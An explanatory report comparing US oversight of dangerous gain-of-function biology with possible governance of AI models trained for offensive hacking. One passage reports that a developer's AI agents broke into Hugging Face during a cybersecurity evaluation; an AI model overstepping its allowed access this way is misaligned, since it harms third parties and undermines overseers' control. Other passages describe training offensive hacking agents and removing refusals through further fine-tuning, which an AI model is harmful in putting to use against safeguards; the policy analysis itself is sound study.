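# Should training AI models for offensive cyber capability be governed like dual-use biological research?

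## What does it mean to govern research as dual-use?

Dual-use research is research whose results can protect people but can also help someone harm them. Governments have written special rules for it mainly in the life sciences, where an experiment meant to prepare for a pandemic might start one. Some researchers now want similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI), including for models that can attack computers. For example, a virologist might propose making a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. An AI developer might propose training a model to break into software so that defenders can find the weak points before criminals do. If either project succeeds, it will create something that could cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

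Scientists and companies have already made both decisions. Virologists made targeted changes to the H5N1 bird flu virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread between them through the air. None of the ferrets that caught it this way died. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, had paid for this and one other H5N1 project, and the dispute over the two brought the phrase "gain of function" into policy debates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). More recently, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's general model "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities" that also refuses fewer security requests. At first, OpenAI offered it only to security vendors, organisations and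 researchers it had vetted.

### Dual use and gain of function

In export law, a dual-use item is one with both civil and military applications. In biosecurity, "dual use" describes legitimate research that someone could turn to harm, a sense that goes back to the US National Research Council's 2004 Fink report. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) compare these two senses in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* and warn against a looser one that covers anything with a good and a bad use. A kitchen knife would count under that looser sense because it can be a weapon, yet it would be strange to blame the manufacturer for a stabbing. They suggest also requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

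US policy adopted the narrower category of dual-use research of concern (DURC). The official definition, quoted in *Balancing Innovation and Safety*, covers life-science research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge or products that others could directly misapply, with a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" excludes a great deal of ordinary microbiology that could help a poisoner only in a roundabout way. The definition also requires a reviewer to judge what is foreseeable before anyone has run the experiment.

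In genetics, gain of function means that a mutation has given an organism a new or stronger ability, which often happens in nature. In policy documents, the phrase refers only to experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Supporters of those experiments argue that viruses mutate anyway, and that knowing the likely changes in advance helps with vaccines and surveillance. Critics reply that safer methods could bring much the same benefit, while an accident or misuse could harm people far outside the laboratory.

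Geneticists and policymakers mean very different things by "gain of function". Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, searched the biomedical index PubMed and found about 20,100 papers with the phrase in the title or abstract. Nearly three quarters dealt with human genes and mentioned no microbe. Only 145 appeared to concern dangerous work, and 59 of those were reviews, commentaries or policy papers. Searching for the phrase can also miss relevant work. The same team collected 62 papers in which researchers moved a sequence from one microbe into another, giving the recipient a function that helps to cause disease. Only a dozen used the term, though many of the experiments only made a harmless microbe stick to cells. Anyone drafting a rule therefore has to describe the dangerous change itself rather than rely on what scientists call their work.

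### Attack, defence and training

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the system should prevent. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. A flaw is called a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know about it, and an N-day once someone has disclosed it but some users have not installed a patch.

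Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. In a penetration test, a specialist breaks into a client's system with permission and reports how they did it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that can run these tests, which an owner can use to find weaknesses to fix and an intruder can use to find a way in.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The developer first has the model predict text and code from an enormous collection, and software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the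 weights, while those of closed models keep them and take users' requests over a network. Offensive cyber capability, meaning the ability to find flaws, exploit them and carry out attacks, can be a deliberate aim of training or a by-product of general training.

A model's ability to do something is easily confused with its willingness to do it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a later model for vetted defenders, responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the ordinary version responded to 1.5%. These response rates do not measure how well either model can hack, so a rule about dangerous capability would need tests that do.

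### The five parts of dual-use governance

Rules for dual-use research come as a set, but a government could copy one without the others. The United States Government (2026) put five of these rules into a single policy on high-risk life-science research, which it issued in July.

- Scope settles which work triggers the rules. From 2012 US officials used a list of 15 pathogens and toxins together with seven experimental effects; a rule can also do without the list and describe the risk in general terms. For an AI model the trigger might be the purpose of the training, the data that goes into it, or a score on a hacking test.
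- Prior review means that somebody examines the plan before the work starts and can change or refuse it. That might be the scientist's own institution or an outside body, and either one can act only on what people can know at that stage.
- Containment keeps the dangerous thing where it is. US laboratories use four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the one below. An AI developer has to contain the weights and also the model's connections to the outside world while it practises attacks, which is the reason for cyber ranges, isolated replicas of real computer systems.
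- Publication control covers what leaves the laboratory as information. Biologists may have to warn a journal before they submit a manuscript. An AI developer can hold back the weights, the training methods, or the details of flaws that a model has found.
- Reach and sanctions are about whom the rules bind and what a breach costs. Many of the US rules for biology apply only to research with federal money, and the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

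United States Government policy on dual-use biological research does not prohibit purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. Offensive cyber research may have no such second step, because an exploit that a model writes can already work.

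### An early proposal to carry the rules over

In a 2024 paper, Grinbaum and Adomaitis made an early attempt to apply DURC to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They observed that these models had become cheap to build and adapt, much as standard biological parts had opened synthetic biology to amateurs. They then rewrote, for language models, each of seven effects that a US biosecurity advisory board had identified in 2007.

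| Effect in biology | Rewritten for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Serves malicious ends such as disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
| Defeats immunity or vaccination | Outruns countermeasures such as fact-checking and watermarks; puts hard-to-spot errors into code, legal texts or medical statements |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Behaves in ways that nobody can predict or detect |
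| Survives, spreads or disperses more easily | Disguises malicious code or intent, and produces output faster than people can control it |
| Infects new hosts or tissues | Costs so little to copy that many more people can misuse it |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | Makes people and professions dependent on AI output |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Develops unforeseen abilities that lead to new harms, including automated cyberattacks |

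Cyberattacks appear in several rows, always among other harms. The rewriting also changes what the criteria describe. In biology, each criterion describes something that a particular experiment might do to a particular agent, so a reviewer can clear one project and stop another. Most of the rewritten criteria describe language models in general, which are cheap and widespread and which people rely on. Grinbaum and Adomaitis therefore conclude that all powerful generative AI research belongs under DURC. That label would apply equally to a developer who trains a large model to translate and one who trains it to write exploits. It is meant to raise awareness and encourage safer work, not to stop either developer.

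Their recommendations are mild, and none would require anyone to get permission before training a model. Developers should test their models against standard benchmarks for deliberate abuse, have independent testers probe them for unintended harm, and publish the results with the model. They should also check the quality of the training data and put hidden watermarks in machine-written text. Filtering should be proportionate to the risk, so that it does not make the language sterile, and everyone from developer to user should agree on norms for sharing responsibility.

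The two authors acknowledge the approach's weak points. DURC rules mostly work through government grants, but the big AI developers are privately funded. Work can also move to another country or continue in secret, so any such framework would lack "teeth". Even in biology, they think, the guidelines failed to make a lasting impact, partly because scientists had to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". Much of the value they still see is political, because treating language models as DURC would publicly acknowledge how much the models affect society.

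The paper mostly considers a model that drafts phishing emails or malicious code for somebody else to use. It does not work through the case of a model that scans a network, picks its own way in and tries again after a failure. Its recommendations set no level of hacking ability that would count as too dangerous, name no reviewer for training runs, and include no safeguards for the model's weights.

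By 2026 models of that kind existed, and Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, applied DURC to them directly. They suggest oversight modelled on biosafety levels, and review boards that would judge, before a new security model is published, how far it might spread dangerous capability. A research model able to sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, for instance, should in their view stay unpublished and be tested only in isolated environments. They also note that cost weakens the comparison, because a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, whereas an existing model costs very little to start using or pass on. The boards would meet before publication, which could be well after training ends.

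### Training, release and use

A government or a company can intervene before or during training, at release, or when a customer sends a request. Intervening at release or later only limits the use of a capability that training has already produced. In August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI delayed a model called Astra after safety tests showed what the company classes as critical hacking ability. The delay kept Astra from customers, but OpenAI still had the weights. At the same time, the company was investigating how its own agents (models that act through software tools) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A rule about who may buy or download a model would not have prevented that break-in.

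European law tends to apply at the later points. Happe and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, as well as systems built solely for scientific research. It is uncertain how far these exemptions extend, for example when a research team releases an agent under an open-source licence.

There are good reasons to wait for a finished model. Developers train models rather than design them by hand, as *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out, so it is not always clear what a model can do. Reviewers have only a forecast before a training run, but they can at least test the model before a release, although it may fail a test only because the testers used the wrong prompt or gave it too few tools. OpenAI has a different reason for looking at use, which is that it thinks the risk also depends on who the user is and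 how much access that person has.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on a target with nine planted weaknesses. Inside a full pipeline of supporting software, the model found all nine. Without the handcrafted components, it found none that a crash could verify, or two if citing the right line of source code was enough. They conclude that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient. The test was small, and the result may not apply to large models that need less help. But it shows how a rule that covers only training could miss capability that people later build around the model.

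In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) doubt that the usual controls will hold at any of these points. They argue that filtering the training data fails because many attacks draw on general reasoning and coding rather than memorised exploits, and that limits on outputs and access fail once attackers have the weights, because a little further training can remove the refusals. They propose that defenders deliberately train offensive agents, confine them to audited cyber ranges, and pass their findings to other agents that can only defend. This proposal also governs training, but it permits the dangerous work and relies on containment to make it safe.

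## How does the United States review dangerous biology?

The United States controls dangerous biology mainly by choosing which experiments it will pay for. Before a federal agency funds a project, someone has to read the plan and judge what the work might create. A policy dated 20 July 2026 replaced the DURC rules and a later framework called P3CO. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, and later Happe and colleagues, had hoped to borrow the DURC rules for AI. The new policy bans federal money for the most dangerous experiments and sends doubtful ones to a new national panel, which does not seem to have started work yet.

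### The Fink report

The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) set the pattern for these rules. Most people call it the Fink report, after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired the committee. The committee named seven "experiments of concern", which would make a vaccine useless, make a microbe resistant to drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, let it infect new hosts, hide it from diagnostic tests, or turn it into a weapon.

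Under the committee's plan, a scientist would have needed approval for any of these from an Institutional Biosafety Committee. About 400 US institutions already had such committees to oversee recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources. The plan also included a new national body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which is why the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* describes the system as tiered.

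The committee wanted regular contact between scientists and government, so that both would hear about problems early, rather than an official list of forbidden research. Funding for biodefence research was rising fast, and the National Academies, the Council's parent body, warned in the same report that this research was likely to pose the hardest dual-use choices. The committee also thought that rules for American researchers alone would have little effect, because the knowledge and tools had already spread widely. It proposed an international forum to encourage similar measures abroad.

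The government did create the NSABB. In 2007 the board reworked the seven experiments into the seven effects that Grinbaum and Adomaitis later adapted for language models. It dropped weapon-making as a separate item and added experiments that make a population easier to infect and experiments that create a new agent or revive an extinct one.

### The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014

The Fink report was only advice. Federal agencies received binding instructions in March 2012, while scientists were arguing about whether to publish the H5N1 ferret experiments. From then on, according to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), agencies had to regularly review the research they funded or carried out on 15 agents and toxins. One aim was to collect information for a better policy later.

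A second policy, in 2014, made scientists' own institutions responsible for the first review. Institutions had to comply from 24 September 2015, a year after the policy's release, according to the University of North Texas' *Regulatory Background*. To meet the policy's test, a project had to involve one of 15 listed agents and be of a kind expected to produce one of seven listed effects. Making the Ebola virus resistant to a drug would have met both requirements. Trying out a disinfectant on Ebola virus would have met only the first, and making a common cold virus resistant to a drug would have met only the second.

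If a project met both parts, reviewers at the institution decided whether it also met the official definition of DURC, which depended on whether someone could directly misapply the results. If the project did, the institution had to take measures to reduce the risk.

Scientists could apply the list of agents with very little judgement, since they know which agents they work with. But the list omitted coronaviruses, so the DURC policies did not cover an experiment on a relative of the SARS virus, whatever the scientist intended to do with it.

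Neither policy banned any experiment. Other laws and treaties, cited in the Federal Register (2014) notice, already prohibited developing or stockpiling biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The category of dual use research of concern (DURC) was for work that had a peaceful justification.

### P3CO and review before funding

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In January 2017 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published guidance on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), which let any agency fund the work again once it had set up a suitable review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own framework that December. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other agency developed one.

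P3CO applied to projects that reviewers could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", rather than to a list of named agents. The term meant a pathogen that was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, was likely to cause serious illness or death, and had been made more transmissible or more virulent. Naturally occurring viruses did not count, however dangerous they were, and neither did routine work on surveillance and vaccines.

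NIH, which is part of HHS, first had scientists judge the merit of a proposal in the usual way. If NIH was considering funding it and thought that it might involve an enhanced pathogen, it sent the proposal to a group of experts at department level. The group could recommend funding, funding with changes, or refusal, and NIH then decided. The framework had eight criteria for approval:

- Independent experts had judged the research scientifically sound.
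- The pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justified the risks.
- No safer method would answer the same question equally well.
- The scientists and their institution could do the work safely and respond to an accident.
- They planned to communicate the results responsibly.
- The type of funding allowed the government to keep overseeing the work.
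- The research was ethically justifiable.

The main difference between P3CO and DURC was that under P3CO, officials outside the scientist's institution reviewed the plan before it was funded. They could recommend against it, but they could also approve making a more dangerous virus if the benefits were good enough. Referral was the weak point, because the department's experts could review only what NIH sent them.

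### The 2024 policy and the order that stopped it

In May 2024 OSTP published a single policy to replace both DURC policies and P3CO. It was due to take effect a year later and had two categories. Category 1 was DURC, expanded to cover many more agents. NIH lists these as all the "select agents" (pathogens and toxins whose possession federal law already regulates), all microbes in the most dangerous of NIH's four risk groups, and most of those in the next group down. Category 2, the successor to P3CO, covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

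Institutions had trouble preparing. NIH issued guidance in January 2025 and promised more, including the format of the documents it would require. By March these details had not come, and the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) and two other organisations wrote to NIH to ask for them. They added that, since the change of president, they no longer knew whom to contact.

In testimony to a US Senate committee, Wolinetz (2024) defended how officials built up these rules. Each policy responded to the threat people saw at the time, but also took years of work with experts, advisory committees and Congress. Wolinetz described the resulting system as arguably the most rigorous in the world and said that other governments drew on it.

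On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. According to NIH's *Implementation Update*, two days later NIH withdrew its guidance on the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June it told researchers that it would terminate or suspend existing projects. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) quotes NIH's definition, which covers research that alters a disease-causing agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility".

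By then, universities had written procedures for the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that, four days after the order, only NIH had issued instructions for applying it. In July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) still considered it unclear whether the older policies governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered. OSTP's 120-day deadline passed at the start of September 2025, and the replacement arrived more than ten months later.

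### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The policy of July 2026 starts with a ban. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which the United States Government defines as work on a biological agent that aims for, produces or carries a "substantial risk" of producing at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's harmful effects worse, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life
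2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it to evade detection
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
7. creating or recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

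The 2012 policy had almost the same seven effects, but applied them to only 15 agents. The current policy applies them to any microbe, toxin or infectious material, or part of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, damage equipment or degrade natural resources. Its drafters call this a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

On its own, that would cover a great deal of ordinary microbiology, so the definition also requires that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include an uncontrolled outbreak that puts so many people in hospital that the health system stops working properly, and a trade restriction on an important farm product. Many of the experiments that Godbold and colleagues collected made a harmless microbe stick to cells. Such a change might count as altering the tissues that a microbe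 can infect, but it would hardly cause harm on that scale.

The likelihood of the outcome decides how the government treats a project. If there is a "substantial risk", agencies cannot fund it. If the research "could potentially" have one of the outcomes, with serious consequences for society, it is "potential DGOF" research, and an agency may fund it after outside review. Under the policy, research must "have the potential" for an outcome in the sense that specialists would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. This should spare scientists from having to consider some of the remote scenarios that, in Grinbaum and Adomaitis's view, had weakened the older guidelines.

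There are no figures for any of these levels, though, so two competent reviewers could agree that an experiment has a one in twenty chance of producing a more transmissible virus and still disagree about whether that is a substantial risk. The United States Government describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" in place of several subjective ones, but scientists are less sure. SEJ's news summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

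The 2026 policy is also unclear about how much benefits count. Under P3CO, large benefits could justify making a more dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy prohibits funding for DGOF research, yet a footnote to the definition says that reviewers should weigh the harm to society against the benefits of research on medical countermeasures. This could mean that a valuable enough experiment is not DGOF research, or only that benefits matter in doubtful cases. Funding for much vaccine and drug research may depend on which reading agencies adopt.

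### One proposal under the 2026 policy

Suppose a virologist at a university wants to know how bird flu might become resistant to a new antiviral drug. The virologist plans to expose the virus to the drug in the laboratory and see which mutations let it survive. Doctors could then watch for those mutations, but the experiment could produce a bird flu virus that the drug no longer stops.

Before applying for federal money, the virologist must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to the answer in writing. The project is probably at least potential DGOF, because resistance to a useful drug is one of the seven outcomes and a resistant bird flu virus might have serious consequences. The application must also name the key people and their institutions, including any foreign partners.

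**The university's analysis.** The virologist then completes an initial analysis of risks and benefits with the university's institutional review entity. This is a committee of at least five people who know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to include local residents. The institutional contact for DGOF certifies under penalty of law that the application is accurate.

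**The funding agency.** NIH reads the attestation for every proposal it is considering for funding, and it must also look for dangerous work that applicants failed to declare. It requests a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan for the virologist's project only if the project is a serious candidate for funding.

The mitigation plan has to change the experiment so that it does not become DGOF research. For instance, the virologist might switch to a weakened strain, or study the drug's target without using a complete virus. The plan also covers safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on who can enter the laboratory, and warning journal publishers before submitting a manuscript. A biosafety plan usually explains how to do dangerous work safely, but the policy states that this plan is not a way to allow DGOF research, or even potential DGOF research. The exclusion of potential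 DGOF research is hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy, which lets agencies fund such projects after review.

NIH passes the documents to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single panel for the whole federal government. Its members are to include officials and specialists in microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and several other fields. Intelligence and defence agencies must have a chance to share what they know. The panel should send NIH a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and NIH then makes the funding decision.

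A faster review, of 30 days or less, is possible if the work responds to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The agency's head or a representative must request it after consulting two senior White House officials, and the potential benefits must exceed the risks.

The panel's members must not have conflicts of interest, and the panel must report its recommendations publicly every year, leaving out sensitive details. It is independent of the virologist and the university, but less independent of the government, which wants the research done, because the funding agencies set up the panel and government officials sit on it.

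**During the work.** If NIH funds the project, the virologist must follow the mitigation plan, and the university committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is doing so and that the plan is still suitable. NIH must approve any changes to it. If something raises the risk, the virologist must halt the research and notify the committee, the institutional contact and NIH, which then consider whether the plan needs changing or the project needs another review.

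A result might also be worse than expected. For example, the resistant virus could turn out to spread more easily too. If the research may now meet the definition of DGOF, the virologist must halt it immediately and notify the same three parties within 24 hours. This applies to every federally funded project in the life sciences, including those the panel never saw because the scientist expected no danger. The Congressional Research Service points out that experiments can unintentionally make a pathogen more virulent or transmissible. Review before funding cannot catch all of these experiments, so the duty to halt is needed for the ones it misses.

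### Audits and penalties

The procedure depends heavily on the first attestation. If the virologist had attested that the project was not potential DGOF research, and neither the university nor NIH had objected, the ITPRB would not have reviewed it. To discourage incorrect attestations, the panel may audit a random sample of up to 25% of all negative attestations each year. There is no minimum, so it could audit very few.

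A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The same can happen to those who fail to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research, even if they acted honestly. Careful scientists therefore have a reason to declare projects they are unsure about, and the panel may receive many harmless ones.

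Grants and contracts must also include a clause stating that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The wording refers to the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. Someone who knowingly makes a false attestation might therefore face a fraud case as well as lose a grant. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the institution that employs them.

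### Who and what the policy leaves out

The ban covers only federal money. Suppose the virologist's university receives federal life-science grants, but a private foundation pays for the bird flu project. The university must still evaluate the project and, if it is DGOF or potential DGOF research, report it to its main federal funder once a year. The policy "strongly encourages" the university to have procedures for stopping DGOF research, but does not forbid the foundation from paying for it.

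The policy only encourages companies without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, although failing to do so might count against them if they later apply for a federal grant or contract. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that Executive Order 14292 separately calls for a strategy on research without federal funding.

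The older select agent rules and export controls remain in force and apply regardless of who funds the research. But the select agent rules are based on a list of pathogens and toxins, so they do not replace a review of what an experiment might create.

The policy is stricter about federal funding for research abroad. Agencies may not fund any life-science research in a "country of concern", or by an institution or person of concern outside the United States. Before funding research in countries with inadequate oversight, they must assess the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work.

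Most purely computational research also stays outside the ban until a proposal includes plans to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous biological projects. Instead, OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. A version of the policy for cyber training would have to drop the computational exemption, because all of that training happens on computers.

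### Is the new system running?

The policy set deadlines for its main parts, counting from 20 July 2026.

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | Agencies establish the ITPRB |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Agencies issue guidance to research institutions; officials list the countries and entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Institutions have their review committees and contacts in place; grants and contracts include the new terms |

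By mid-November 2026 the panel was about a month overdue, and there was still no public sign of it. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, includes federal notices up to 16 November but does not mention the ITPRB. It keeps the July policy on a watchlist, with advice to continue monitoring for agency guidance. That guidance was not due until 17 November, so the list does not show whether it came on time. Another passage in the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance on how they themselves will carry it out, so part of the guidance could come as late as January.

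The suspension from May 2025 continues during this delay. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH has identified as potential DGOF research stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements. These projects can go through the new review only when both the guidance and the panel exist. Universities must also have their own procedures in place before submitting a potential DGOF proposal. There are detailed steps for reviewing a project like the bird flu study, but as far as the public record shows, there is not yet a panel to send it to.

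## What did the gain-of-function pauses achieve?

The projects waiting for the new panel are part of the third pause in gain-of-function research since 2012. Influenza researchers called the first pause themselves, the White House ordered the second, and President Trump's executive order led to the third. The pauses gave officials time to write new rules and delayed or changed some experiments, but nobody has shown that they made an accident less likely.

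| | Halt of 2012–13 | Funding pause of 2014–17 | Suspension since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Dispute over the H5N1 ferret experiments | The same dispute, and safety incidents at government laboratories | Executive Order 14292, after years of argument about the origin of COVID-19 |
| Who imposed it | Influenza researchers from several countries | The White House | The President; NIH chose the projects |
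| Work stopped | No known count | 21 projects | 40 projects at first, and at least several more later |
| Exemptions | No formal system | 10 of the 21 | Apparently none of the 40 by summer 2026 |
| What ends it | The researchers resumed work in 2013 | HHS published P3CO in December 2017 | Agency guidance and a working review panel |

### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

In January 2012 an international group of researchers agreed to stop gain-of-function work on H5N1, and they did not resume it until 2013, according to The Verge's *White House halts research into super strains of infectious diseases* (2014). They had first announced a 60-day pause. The halt had no legal force, and the researchers themselves decided when it was safe to start again.

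In October 2014, after a series of safety incidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that researchers expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The incidents were unrelated to the ferret studies, but the Congressional Research Service lists them with the H5N1 dispute as reasons for the pause. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this work, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts that it believed the pause covered. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said that it had covered 21 projects in total and that NIH had let 10 of them continue.

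Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, led one of the two ferret studies. Greenfieldboyce (2014) reported that on the day of the announcement, Kawaoka promised not to start new projects and to consult NIH about experiments already under way.

A laboratory could keep its grant during the pause. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS agency that coordinated P3CO reviews, describes two influenza projects in its official record, *Research Reviews*. NIH had funded both before the pause, and it let the scientists spend the money on other research under the same grants. When the pause ended, the original experiments needed a P3CO review before they could restart. NIH referred them for review in 2018 and released the money for them in 2019, more than four years after the pause began.

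Officials used the 2014 pause to work out what they wanted to control. In 2016 the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small share of experiments that might need extra oversight. The P3CO framework, the clearest product of the pause, followed in 2017.

### Four referrals under P3CO

HHS reviewed only four projects under P3CO. Older accounts give three, because the last referral came in 2024.

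- The two influenza projects from 2014 concerned how H7N9 and other bird flu viruses spread through the air or between mammals. The reviewers approved both with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and NIH made the changes a condition of funding. They found no safer method that would have answered the same questions equally well.
- In 2019 NIH referred a proposal from a network of influenza research centres. The reviewers rejected the part that involved enhanced pathogens, and NIH funded the rest.
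- In 2024 they rejected the enhanced-pathogen part of another proposal, and NIH funded none of it.

The panel's review was stricter than some critics suggest. According to ASPR, none of the four experiments the panel saw went ahead unmodified, whereas *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) states that almost all of them did.

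It is harder to say whether four referrals were too few. NIH told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the DURC list (GAO, *High Risk Research*, 2026). Many of those would never have met P3CO's definition, so a better comparison would be the number of proposals that NIH staff considered referring but did not. That number does not seem to be public.

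A committee at NIAID decided which proposals to refer. If it thought a proposal needed a full review, the scientist could go through with the review, change or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. Some scientists may have dropped a risky experiment at this point, in which case P3CO influenced more research than the four reviews suggest. The committee, which belonged to the institute that wanted to fund the research, may also have let risky work through. Outsiders cannot tell which happened more often.

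The NSABB was worried too. It found that NIH referred few projects and had vague internal procedures, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

HHS kept much of the process secret:

- **The reviewers.** In 2023 GAO asked HHS to say who took part in the reviews, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria.
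- **The threshold for referral.** GAO also wanted a standard for "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that decided whether a project needed review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*.
- **Refused proposals.** HHS does not publish proposals that it did not fund, so nobody outside can compare a refusal with an approval.
- **Results of DURC reviews.** In December 2024 HHS agencies sent the White House a report on the risks they had found and the precautions taken, but they did not publish this information.

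HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the 2023 recommendations, and had not carried them out by December 2025. It withheld the reviewers' fields of expertise and the number of proposals it turned down. Some secrecy is reasonable because a refused proposal might describe how to make a dangerous virus, but that would not explain withholding this information.

### The Wuhan grant

One grant made the dispute over referral much more heated. In 2014 NIH funded the EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there gave a bat virus called WIV1 the spike proteins of eight other coronaviruses. A spike protein helps a virus attach to a cell. The modified viruses could infect human cells.

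Part of this work took place during the funding pause. In May 2016 EcoHealth told NIH that its Chinese partners had already built hybrid viruses. It proposed testing whether these viruses could infect cells and building hybrids with parts of the MERS virus. NIH managers referred the plan to an internal committee, which approved it despite concerns, according to emails described in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

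Critics say the pause should have stopped the project and that HHS should later have reviewed it under P3CO. NIH concluded that neither rule applied. Defenders of that decision argue that unmodified WIV1 could already infect human cells, so the experiment did not make the virus more transmissible. This is a serious argument about what counts as an enhancement, but NIH settled it internally.

In a Daily Caller News Foundation article republished by Village News (2021), Rutgers molecular biologist Richard Ebright said that the leaders of NIAID and NIH had "systematically nullified" P3CO by declining to forward proposals for outside review. An NIH representative confirmed that NIAID had not forwarded the Wuhan grant, but one case, even an important one, does not establish a systematic practice.

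It also does not establish where COVID-19 came from. In December 2024, the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus probably emerged through a laboratory or research accident, while the Democratic minority said a natural origin was still plausible.

### The suspension of 2025 and the tuberculosis projects

NIH carried out the suspension through *NOT-OD-25-127* (2025), which ended support for projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended the others. The University of Maine told its staff that grant holders had until 30 June to check their own research for projects that NIH had missed.

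NIH's leaders and staff disagreed about what belonged on the list. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that NIAID staff had identified projects that might fall under the definition, then "inappropriately" judged which ones did and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered the staff to submit the full list. A final decision on each project would come later, under the new policy.

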